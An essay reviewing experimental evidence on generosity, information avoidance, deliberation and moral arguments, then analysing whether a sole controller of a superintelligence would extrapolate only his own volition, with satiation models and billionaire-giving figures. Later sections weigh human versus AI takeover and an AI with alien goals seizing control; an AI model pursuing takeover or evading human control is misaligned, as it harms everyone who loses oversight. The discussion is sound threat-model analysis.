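Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online record of replications, most of his results held up, but they found that people give less when the rules also let them take money from the stranger. In *Taking games*, Flage (2025) pooled 39 experiments in which the money starts out with the stranger and the dictator decides how much to take. People left the stranger more than people give in the ordinary game, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which psychologists call a small effect. The same person can therefore look more or less selfish depending on how the experimenter arranges the choice. Sex makes even less difference. In *Are women more generous than men*, Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2021) used raw data on 15,016 people and found that women gave only 4 percentage points more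 than men.

A dictator who gives nothing may still be less selfish than Contented Victor. Each dollar he gives away brings the stranger only one dollar, and he has no reason to think the stranger needs it more. He could therefore care 30 per cent as much about the stranger's gain as about his own and still keep everything, whereas caring just over 2 per cent as much was enough to free Victor's servants.

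In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), James Andreoni and John Miller asked 176 students to divide tokens between themselves and another person at various exchange rates. At the best rate, a student could give the other person $3 by giving up $1. Nearly a quarter of the students kept everything at every rate. Those students cared about the other person less than a third as much as about themselves, but the experiment can't show whether they cared less than 2 per cent as much.

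### Knowing more

People sometimes avoid facts that would make them feel obliged to be generous. In an experiment that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published in 2007, participants could take $6, which gave another person $1, or take $5, which gave the other person $5. When participants could see both people's payoffs, about three-quarters gave up the extra dollar.

The experimenters then hid the other person's payments from a second group. Taking the $6 might hurt the other person or might be better for both, and participants could find out for free by clicking a button. Many took the $6 without clicking. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments of this kind, with 6,531 participants in total. About 40 per cent of people avoided the information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when the experimenters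 supplied it.

This is good evidence for the "knew more" clause. These people resemble the Fred who refuses to discuss whether the diamond is in box B, and a machine that told them what they were avoiding would make some of them kinder. But about a quarter of the fully informed group in the original experiment took the $6 anyway. That fraction is rough, because the group had only 19 members. Still, those who took the $6 already knew all the payments, so more information about the payments could not have changed their choice.

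### Thinking longer

The best-known experiments on deliberation seemed to show that it makes people more selfish. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued in 2012 that many people cooperate out of habit because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life. On their account, when these people stop to think, they notice that they would gain more from being selfish in the case in front of them. If this is right, the "thought faster" clause might make humanity stingier.

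Rand and his colleagues put students in groups of four and gave each student $4 to keep or contribute to a common fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and divided it equally among the four, so for every 2 cents a student contributed, that student lost 1 cent and the other three gained 1 cent each. Some students had to decide within 10 seconds, and the rest had to wait at least 10 seconds. Among those who obeyed the instructions, the hurried students contributed 15 percentage points more of their money than those who had to wait.

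Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Across all participants, the hurried group contributed 0.37 points less than the group that waited, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The same calculation on the original data gives a difference of 8.6 points, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could be zero.

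The original result probably came from excluding people who broke the time limits. When Bouwmeester and colleagues dropped these people from the replication, a gap of 10 points appeared. Suppose that half of all students decide quickly and contribute 60 per cent, while the other half decide slowly and contribute 40 per cent. If the instructions have no effect, the hurried group and the other group both average 50 per cent. Removing the slow students from the hurried group for missing the deadline raises its average to 60 per cent, even though hurrying did not change what anyone contributed.

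Two-thirds of the hurried students missed the deadline, which weakened the test. In 20 of the laboratories, the hurried students still took less time, averaging between 11 and 16 seconds, while the other students averaged between 22 and 34. The instructions roughly doubled the time students spent thinking, but it was still less than a minute on average.

Other studies discouraged thought in different ways, such as making people remember a long number while they decided. Rand pooled 67 studies in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) and still found that intuition favoured cooperation when the selfish choice always earned more. But in the time-pressure studies, the difference was only 1.3 points when the analysis included every participant. Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (2020) and detected an effect only when they included six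 that had urged people to rely on emotion rather than reason.

Cooperating differs slightly from giving because a cooperator may hope that others will cooperate too. Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens (2020), in *Altruism, fast and slow*, therefore looked only at decisions to give money to a passive stranger or a charity. Across 60 experiments with 12,574 people, discouraging thought changed giving by a negligible 0.015 standard deviations. It made people significantly more selfish in eight experiments and significantly more generous in five.

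An average effect of zero could hide thought making some people kinder and others more selfish. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, a meta-analysis of eight studies with 5,232 people, found that among people with selfish preferences, those who took longer to choose cooperated more, while among people with generous preferences, those who took longer cooperated less. This pattern doesn't establish that thinking makes selfish people more cooperative, because nobody was assigned to think for longer. The meta-analysis offers a simpler explanation, that people with strong preferences choose quickly and the slower ones were undecided from the start. If so, a thoroughly selfish person would decide at once, and extra time wouldn't make them more generous.

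### Hearing arguments

Yudkowsky's later account of extrapolation includes considering more arguments, and several researchers have tested arguments for giving to charity.

*Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his co-authors, reports early experiments in which a moving story about a person in need raised donations but a philosophical argument did not. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then ran a contest to find a better argument. In the winning entry, Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer pointed out that $25 can save a child from going blind, and asked readers what they would pay to save their own child's sight. According to an account in Nautilus, about 335 people read each of the five best arguments. The average donation ranged from $3.32 to $3.98 depending on the argument, compared with $2.58 among people who read a passage from a school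 science book.

Kirstan Brodie, Jason Nemirow, Cushman and Schwitzgebel later tested all 90 entries on 8,982 people, who could each donate from a possible $10 bonus. They report in *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* that arguments did better if they mentioned children, described exactly what a donation would achieve, or stressed that a small cost could bring a large benefit. It helped less to say that all persons are equivalent or to answer objections.

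That result is awkward for anyone who expects Nagel's argument to persuade egoists, because its main premise is that other people are equally real. The more effective features direct attention to particular people and what would happen to them. A reader who responds to these features probably already cared about blind children but had not been thinking about them.

In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020), Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues told participants that they might win $100 and asked how much of it they would donate. Some first read a version of Singer's argument that a person who would rescue a child drowning nearby should also help children far away. These participants pledged $41.83 on average, compared with $35.66 among those who read no appeal. The evidence for an effect is not strong, because the difference is statistically significant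 at the usual threshold only if one assumes beforehand that the argument could not reduce giving.

The share of people who pledged any of a prize they had not yet won rose only slightly, from 80.6 to 83.8 per cent, so about one in six still pledged nothing. About $1.40 of the $6.17 difference came from more people giving, and the rest came from larger gifts. The argument seems mostly to have led people who would have given anyway to give more.

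The studies of meat-eating are more relevant to Victor's servants, because they concern animals, who have no vote and can't return a favour. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020), 1,332 students studied the ethics of either eating meat or charity. The researchers had campus food receipts for 495 of them. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 28 to 25 per cent among students who had studied meat, and did not change among those who had studied charity.

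Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, had students read a ten-page argument and discuss it for 50 minutes. The share who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 per cent before the class to 54 per cent a few days after it. Half the classes also watched a film of factory farms, which made no further difference to their opinions. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent among the 113 students with receipts, and stayed constant among 226 students who had not taken the courses.

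These results are impressive for less than an hour of discussion, but it is less clear how long they last. The economists Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante gave students a talk about meat, health and climate change, and found in 2020 that the effect on purchases disappeared within the academic year. Their later paper, *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (2023), reports a longer-lasting effect. Students who ate less meat after such a talk may have done so for their own health, as an egoist could.

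### Deciding without knowing who one is

Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested a kind of reasoning closer to the name-deleting test that Yudkowsky used on Dennis. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), they asked people what they would want if they were equally likely to be anyone affected by a decision, then had them make the decision in its ordinary form. Across seven experiments with 6,261 participants, this exercise made them more likely to choose the option that helped more people. In one experiment, participants chose which of two charities would receive a real donation, and the exercise led more of them to pick the more effective one. The researchers funded the donation, so this result shows that people became more impartial between strangers, but not that they would give up anything of their own.

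In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues put participants' own interests at stake. Participants gathered wood in a group game in which some members had fields with many more trees than others. Each chose a principle for an AI assistant, either to help mainly those with the best fields, which would produce the most wood, or to help mainly those with the worst. In five studies with 2,508 people, those who did not know which field they would get more often chose to help the worst-off. Participants then learned their positions and could choose again. Those who had first chosen without knowing their field were more likely to keep their original choice, even when changing it would have benefited them.

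This second choice is better evidence of what people endorse than a donation is, because they knew what they would give up under their principle. They may also have disliked looking inconsistent, which is a different motive from caring about the people with bad fields.

The veil of ignorance exercise is most naturally seen as an aid to thinking, but it changes the question as well as improving the answer. Knowing more and thinking faster would not make Victor forget who he is. If designers made him reason as though he had forgotten, they would be using an impartial rule to get a generous answer, which they could do without changing him. The veil also covered only the players. A game in which the trees could suffer would have better tested how the method treats outsiders.

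### The wish to be better

Professional ethicists think about morality for decades, so comparing them with other professors is the nearest thing to a long-term study of reflection. Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust made this comparison for many kinds of behaviour, including giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers and stealing library books, and found that the ethicists behaved no better. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries in 2019, with 417 professors, and found the same on nearly every question. The main exception was that the ethicists there were more likely to avoid meat.

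In the American survey, which Schwitzgebel and Rust published in 2014, 60 per cent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of the non-philosophers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

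An ethicist who thinks eating meat is wrong but still eats it is like reluctant Victor, so this finding doesn't show that reflection is useless. If she would gladly lose her appetite for meat, extrapolation would follow her judgement under the clause about "the people we wished we were". Experiments that measure only behaviour will therefore underestimate how much extrapolation would change her. They may overestimate it for someone who donates because the researcher seems to expect it and later regrets the gift.

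Such wishes may not be common. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked people which of their traits they wanted to change. Participants were generally less interested in becoming more honest or compassionate than in changing traits with little moral significance, such as anxiety. They may have thought they were compassionate enough already. Either way, the finding gives only weak support to Yudkowsky's belief that everyone wishes to be better, if "better" means morally better.

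### Growing up together

The strongest evidence of lasting change comes from children. After Delhi began requiring private schools to give free places to poor children, Gautam Rao compared rich pupils who had poor classmates with rich pupils who had none. *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt* (2019) reports that those with poor classmates shared more money in dictator games and discriminated less against the poor. In Germany, Fabian Kosse and colleagues randomly assigned some primary-school children to spend time with a mentor for a year. *The Formation of Prosociality* (2020) reports that these children became more generous and trusting than the others, and still were two years after the programme ended.

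These studies support the "grown up farther together" clause, at least for children. Nobody knows how well the results apply to a 50-year-old man with settled habits, and Victor, who is content, could still refuse the company of others.

### How many people would stay selfish

These experiments don't support a design that depends on every egoist changing. In each experiment that reports individual choices, some people stay selfish after receiving the information or the argument. Researchers also rarely test the same people for long enough to learn whether those who keep everything in one game are selfish in general, and none of these experiments identifies contented egoists and follows them as they reflect.

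The designer may need much less, since just over 2 per cent was enough for the servants. Most people already seem to care about human strangers far more than that. The three-quarters of participants who gave up $1 so that a stranger could have $4 more valued the stranger's gain at least a quarter as much as their own, if a dollar was worth the same to both. The stakes were tiny, and a household of servants might tempt them more than a dollar did, but a quarter leaves a wide margin above 2 per cent.

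The evidence is much less comforting for nonhumans. After a class on the suffering of farm animals, 46 per cent of the students still did not agree that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong, and the students with receipts still bought meat about three-quarters as often as before. Most of the students were presumably not egoists and would have given a stranger a few dollars. Victor's servants would be artificial minds, so they would have as much to fear from people like these students as from Victor.

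## When one person or a small group controls the system

If Victor alone controls the superintelligence, nobody else's volition limits what he can get. The ten people who would use half their influence to free the servants have none. If Dennis is in charge, his wish to own the world doesn't have to compete with an equal split. The system extrapolates only its controller's volition, so what happens to everyone else depends on how much concern for them that extrapolated volition includes.

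### Extrapolating only oneself

In online discussions of CEV, several participants have argued that anyone who builds the machine should want it to extrapolate him alone.

1. The builder's extrapolated volition contains everything he would care about after reflection, including other people.
2. If he would want other people's volitions to count, a machine that extrapolates only him will count them, to exactly the degree he would want.
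3. If the machine extrapolates everyone from the start, other people's volitions will count even where he would object.
4. Therefore, by his own standard, extrapolating only himself is at least as good as extrapolating everyone.

If Nora builds the machine and would want every human to have an equal say, everyone gets one, but if contented Victor builds it, only he has a say. One participant says that the calculation should include altruism, and that compromises made to win other people's cooperation belong outside it.

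The argument is nearly a tautology. Let V(outcome) be how good an outcome is according to the builder's extrapolated volition. A machine that extrapolates only him picks the available outcome with the highest V, so

V(outcome from extrapolating him) ≥ V(outcome from extrapolating everyone)

The same line is true of anyone else, with their own V. By that reasoning, Nora should extrapolate her own volition and al-Qaeda's programmers should extrapolate theirs, so nobody has a reason to support another person's machine. In Arbital's example, Alice asks Carol to agree, "as a matter of morality and justice", that the AI should carry out Alice's volition and not Bob's. Carol has no reason to agree unless she expects Alice's volition to be closer to her own than Bob's is, and even then she might as well ask for everyone to be included.

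The entry also considers a builder who says that whatever he does comes from his own wishes and is therefore selfish, so he might as well declare himself God-Emperor of the Universe. It replies that he is being a jerk and could do something less jerkish. This reply may shame reluctant Victor, but it won't shame contented Victor, because he doesn't mind being a jerk.

Altruists also find the argument attractive. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the proposal, supports a reasonable extrapolation of the writer's own values but not of humanity's, because some people want to spread life through the universe regardless of suffering, and some want sinful children to burn forever. Another participant in the online discussions would extrapolate only the team that builds the AI, and expects the result to respect everyone. Someone replies that if the team's volition resembled humanity's, extrapolating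 the team would be no safer. To prefer the team, the participant must fear that humanity's volition contains something repugnant, and people outside the team can fear the same about the team's.

The argument also assumes that the builder is equally likely to succeed no matter whose volition he extrapolates. Suppose Victor values the outcome of extrapolating his own volition at 100, the outcome of extrapolating everyone's at 70, and failure at 0. If he has a 50 per cent chance of success alone and a 90 per cent chance with other people's help, going alone has an expected value of 50 and including them has an expected value of 63. He should include them, however selfish he is. But once he has secure control of a working machine, he no longer needs their help and can choose the outcome he values at 100.

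Taken strictly, the argument applies even to a person's own future self. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who trusts nobody whose values differ even slightly from his own. This person must also distrust his future self, because a book, a love affair or indigestion might change his values. He concludes that he must become dictator at this precise moment, but the moment passes before he finishes the thought. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion, but thinks some common assumptions about AI risk lead towards it.

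Someone in the online discussions objects that even one person is a loose group of parts that want different things. Reluctant Victor has both a love of comfort and a sense of shame, and the machine could serve either one better by ignoring the other. Extrapolating one person therefore requires a rule for combining wishes.

### When selfish wants run out

The argument from satiation is more hopeful. A sole controller would be so rich that he would soon have everything he wanted for himself, and even slight altruism might then be enough to determine how he used the rest of his wealth. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines this argument as part of a broader discussion of whether people in the future would converge on good values and act on them.

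As people get richer, they value each extra unit of wealth spent on themselves less, as Dennis and his companions did. A unit spent on others keeps most of its value, because a second rescued child matters as much as the first, at least to someone who cares about children impartially.

Suppose Victor controls 1,000,000 units of resources and keeps x of them. He chooses x to maximise

0.99·ln(x) + 0.01·0.001·(1,000,000 − x)

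The first part is his own welfare, with a weight of 99 per cent. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as x grows. The second part is the good he does by giving the rest away, at 0.001 per unit, with a weight of only 1 per cent. An extra unit for himself is worth 0.99/x to him, and an extra unit for others is worth 0.00001. He goes on adding to his own share until these are equal:

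0.99/x = 0.00001

x = 99,000

He gives away the other 901,000 units, about 90 per cent, even though he gives his own welfare 99 times as much weight as the good of others. He would still keep only 99,000 if he had a billion units, but he would give nothing if he had fewer than 99,000. Someone who looks entirely selfish today might therefore give away nearly everything once he controlled a superintelligence.

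The result is sensitive to the assumptions, though.

| How he values his own share | How he values others' share | He keeps | Others get |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(x), weight 0.99 | 0.001 per unit, weight 0.01 | 99,000 | 901,000 |
| ln(x), weight 0.999 | 0.001 per unit, weight 0.001 | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| ln(x), weight 0.99 | ln(units given), weight 0.01 | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| √x, weight 0.99 | 0.001 per unit, weight 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
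| 0.001 per unit, weight 0.99 | 0.001 per unit, weight 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| ln(x), weight 1 | weight 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

When his altruism is a tenth as strong, others get almost nothing, though a much larger fortune would restore the first result. If his altruism fades as quickly as his selfishness, he gives away 1 per cent however rich he is. This could describe a man who wants to feel that he has done something for other people, and feels it after doing a little. With the square root, his selfish wants weaken as he gets richer, but so slowly that he would start giving only if he had more than about 2.45 billion units. If his altruism is zero, as contented Victor's is, he gives nothing at any level of wealth.

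A large gift also doesn't prevent Victor from being cruel with what he keeps. He would free his servants if he cared about their welfare just over 2 per cent as much as his own. Here the figure is only about 1 per cent, so he may still own miserable servants after giving away nine-tenths of the world.

### Wants that keep growing

Forethought accepts that satiation will probably lead people to spend a larger share of their resources altruistically, but doubts that they will spend most of their resources that way. People will eventually spend the most on the wants that weaken most slowly as they are satisfied, and some of these are selfish. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies as a hobby. Someone else might want more and more shrines to himself, knowing that they do nobody else any good.

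Copying makes the problem worse, because it can turn a want that satiates into one that doesn't. Suppose Victor has x units to divide equally among n copies of himself, and counts each copy's welfare as his own. Each copy gets x/n units, so his total welfare is

n·ln(x/n)

Victor's total welfare is highest when each copy has about 2.7 units, which gives a total of about 0.37 times the number of units he has. Each copy still satiates, but Victor as a whole does not, because he can always use the next 2.7 units for another copy. With a million units, he could support about 368,000 copies with a total welfare of about 368,000, compared with 13.8 if he kept everything for one body. Giving a unit away is worth only 0.00001 to him, so he would give nothing. The calculation assumes that making a copy uses none of his units and that Victor cares about his copies as he cares about himself. If he thinks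 of them as strangers who resemble him, he has no selfish reason to make them.

The desire for status is different because it depends on what other people have. Forethought's example is someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than his rival has. A sole ruler could satisfy this desire with a single installation if he stopped anyone else from building one. Two rulers who each wanted the larger collection might keep building until they ran out of galaxies.

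Exercising power over others may also require few resources but harm many people. A ruler who enjoys being obeyed could give everyone a comfortable house and still refuse them any say in how they live. The calculation above would make him look generous because it counts only the units he gives away.

Carlsmith says the idea that selfish values will "saturate" and leave impartial ones to dominate is a convenient empirical hypothesis that needs evidence. He also asks why, if saturation makes a human safe, designers couldn't give an AI values that saturate too.

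The evidence is discouraging. Forethought puts the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion. With a real return of 5 per cent, they could give away $800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes, but they give about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that. Forethought also finds very little correlation today between how rich people are and what proportion they give, and suggests that the correlation might even be negative within rich countries. This looks more like the Victor whose altruism fades as quickly as his selfishness than the one who keeps 99,000 units. But the evidence is only suggestive, because a billionaire has far less than someone who controls a superintelligence would, and many billionaires plan to give money away when they die.

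### What people buy

A contributor to an online debate about the goals of AI alignment argues that if AI does what people want, its main effect will be to make them richer, and they will use their new wealth as they use their present wealth. In 2019, the typical American household spent about 3.1 per cent of its money on gifts and charity. He concedes that this is not a full measure of altruism, but he thinks most economic agents are essentially selfish. He expects consumers to shape the future more than moral philosophy does, because most of them have little interest in changing their preferences through reflection.

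He does not think selfishness is always bad, since rich people who spend money on themselves may be as happy as rich people who spend it on one another. He worries about those who aren't consumers. Most people eat meat, though many admit in private that they dislike the suffering it causes. He predicts that selfish preferences will usually win such conflicts in the future too.

One reply uses the satiation argument. The writer asks what selfish consumption would look like a million years from now, and suspects that people would easily satisfy their selfish desires and leave most resources to moral values that can grow without limit. He also points out that markets select people who are good at accumulating resources, but leave them considerable freedom in how to use those resources. He worries less about selfishness than about moral and philosophical mistakes, and would make humanity better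 at philosophy before making it less selfish.

The first writer answers that people are already much richer than their ancestors and not obviously more altruistic. Spending habits are weak evidence of how people would act with extreme wealth, because a household that gives away 3 per cent has to pay for housing and transport first. How people use their free time is better evidence of whether they would reflect, since they could already spend more of it questioning their values, and few do. Another participant imagines a library containing the solution to every alignment problem, and expects most visitors to choose the book about becoming a quadrillionaire over the one about doing the most good.

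### Who ends up in control

An average consumer may be the wrong model for someone who controls a superintelligence. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note, Davidson (2025) thinks that a person who uses AI to seize power is more likely than most to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate people). He also thinks people are more prone than AI systems to sadism and revenge. If he is right, people like spiteful Victor are overrepresented among would-be dictators. Satiation would not protect others from him, because their suffering is one of the things he wants.

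But Davidson also gives a reason for hope. Bad people often mistreat others because they gain by it. A ruler with secure power and highly advanced technology gains much less, so he might behave better after taking over than before. This fits contented Victor quite well. If machines without feelings can do his housework equally well, he has no reason to prefer servants who suffer. If he doesn't care about the servants at all, he also has no reason to avoid them, and his choice might depend on which option the system offered him first. Even a trace of concern for them would lead him to choose the machines.

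Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, partly because developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest, though he notes that future training may reward these traits less. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The two sides disagree mainly about AI. Even if a human ruler would be better than an AI with alien goals, that ruler could still be terrible for the servants.

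*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* is more optimistic about the people who build the system. It argues that anyone who can align a superintelligence must be unusually competent and sane, and that such people also tend to be willing to leave the future to others. It adds that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their present morals, so they would prefer to leave room for moral growth.

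These two arguments may be about different people, since a politician or a thief could take control of a machine that careful engineers had built. The point about moral growth gives a builder a reason to extrapolate his own volition, but not to include anyone else's. Contented Victor, for example, can welcome fifty more years of thought because he expects to spend them finding better ways to look after himself.

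### Whether a ruler would listen to his better self

Everything so far assumes that the machine extrapolates its controller's wishes, but a sole ruler can instead tell it to follow his orders. Forethought says a surprising number of readers of its drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing an excellent future. They reasoned that he would use a superintelligence's advice to work out what was truly valuable, and would then want to bring it about.

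The essay gives several reasons to doubt this. He might allow only reflection that cannot challenge his starting beliefs, as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and then ask them how to carry it out. He might also reject its conclusions. For example, someone who wants to buy his partner a birthday present may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection he would no longer think his partner's interests more important than a stranger's, but he will probably still buy the present.

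The adviser could try to explain the reasoning, but the ruler might not be able to follow it. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. If moral beliefs motivate the people who hold them, a selfish ruler also has a reason to avoid acquiring them, because they might lead him to act less selfishly. Someone who just wants more of what he likes, including power, can use superintelligent advice to get it without asking what is good.

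Carlsmith doubts that different people would arrive at the same values even if they all reflected. He quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of conflicting parts, with eventual goals that depend on how they happen to resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith points out that human minds are tangled too, so two rulers who started with similar values could end up with very different ones. He still thinks many humans would produce a much better future than an AI that turned everything into paperclips.

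### Sharing control among a few

Adding a few more people helps if one of them cares about the servants. Forethought describes a trade in which a group with ordinary values takes the Milky Way, and a group that wants as much happiness as possible takes all the other galaxies. Each gets nearly everything it wants. Nora could similarly offer Victor some of her share if he frees his servants. If the household is worth only 10 points to him, she may not have to offer much.

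But a small group is less likely to include someone like Nora. If one person in a hundred would make such an offer, a random group of ten has slightly less than a 10 per cent chance of including anyone who would, and the people who gain control of a superintelligence won't be a random sample. The trade also gives Victor a motive to threaten Nora. If he knows that she will trade to prevent suffering, he can create servants he doesn't want and demand something from her in exchange for releasing them. Forethought warns that if people carry out even a small fraction of such threats, they could destroy much of the future's value.

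Carlsmith notes that egoists are "unaligned" with one another, because each wants things for themselves. Five egoists may still agree on equal shares, as Dennis and his companions did, but they have no selfish reason to include a sixth person who cannot threaten them.

People who defend an equal say for everyone sometimes answer that powerful groups have shared control before. One participant in an online debate says those groups acted out of self-interest, because modern economies depended on the work and ideas of ordinary people, and governments that let those people flourish gained an advantage. Superintelligent machines could do that work instead. Another participant thinks a bargain among a few powerful people is far more likely than equal weights. A third replies that people can check and agree on a simple rule more easily than a complicated one, and that without agreement they may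 race one another and lose everything. That may be true before anyone has won, but afterward the winners would not need an agreement to avoid a race.

### Asking a controller to accept altruism

Designers can't impose altruism on somebody who has full control of the machine. The contributors' vote doesn't help either if Victor is the only contributor, because he would be voting on his own extrapolated volition. Altruism can be built in only if he accepts it voluntarily.

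In the debate about economic consumption, one participant suggests that people would buy an AI that tricked them into keeping to their exercise plans, and might jointly build one that restrained their selfishness for their grandchildren's sake. Reluctant Victor might well want such an AI, provided he ordered it before he got used to the household.

If contented Victor decides how AI is designed, he will choose a tool over an AI with its own goals. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill compares one extreme of AI design to a hammer, which its owner can use to hit a nail or somebody's head. At the other extreme is an AI with goals entirely its own, which helps only if it is paid or happens to want to. He thinks the interesting question is where between these extremes AI should be.

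If the satiation argument is right, designers can leave a controller's values alone, provided he already has some altruism of the kind that doesn't fade. They would still want him to accept a ban on creating minds that suffer, since satiation affects how much he gives away but not what he does with the rest. He would lose very little by accepting the ban if unfeeling machines could do the same work, and even an egoist might agree to it in return for a small favour.

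If the sceptics are right, the people whose altruism matters most are the least likely to accept any. A ruler who wants endless copies of himself loses something he values with every unit of resources he shares. Designers would then have to get his agreement before he has control, while he still has something to fear. Take an egoist whose welfare is ln(x), who can either fight for all 1,000,000 units or accept a guaranteed 99,000 while everyone else shares the rest. If losing would leave him with a single unit (worth 0), he should fight only if his chance of winning is above 83 per cent, because ln(99,000) is about 11.5 and ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8. For the ruler who wants endless copies, a chance of about 10 per cent would be enough, because his welfare rises in proportion to his resources.

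Even the egoist who accepts the deal has a reason to break it once he is safely in charge. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, but such a contract would bind him only if he had given up the power to change the system that enforces it.
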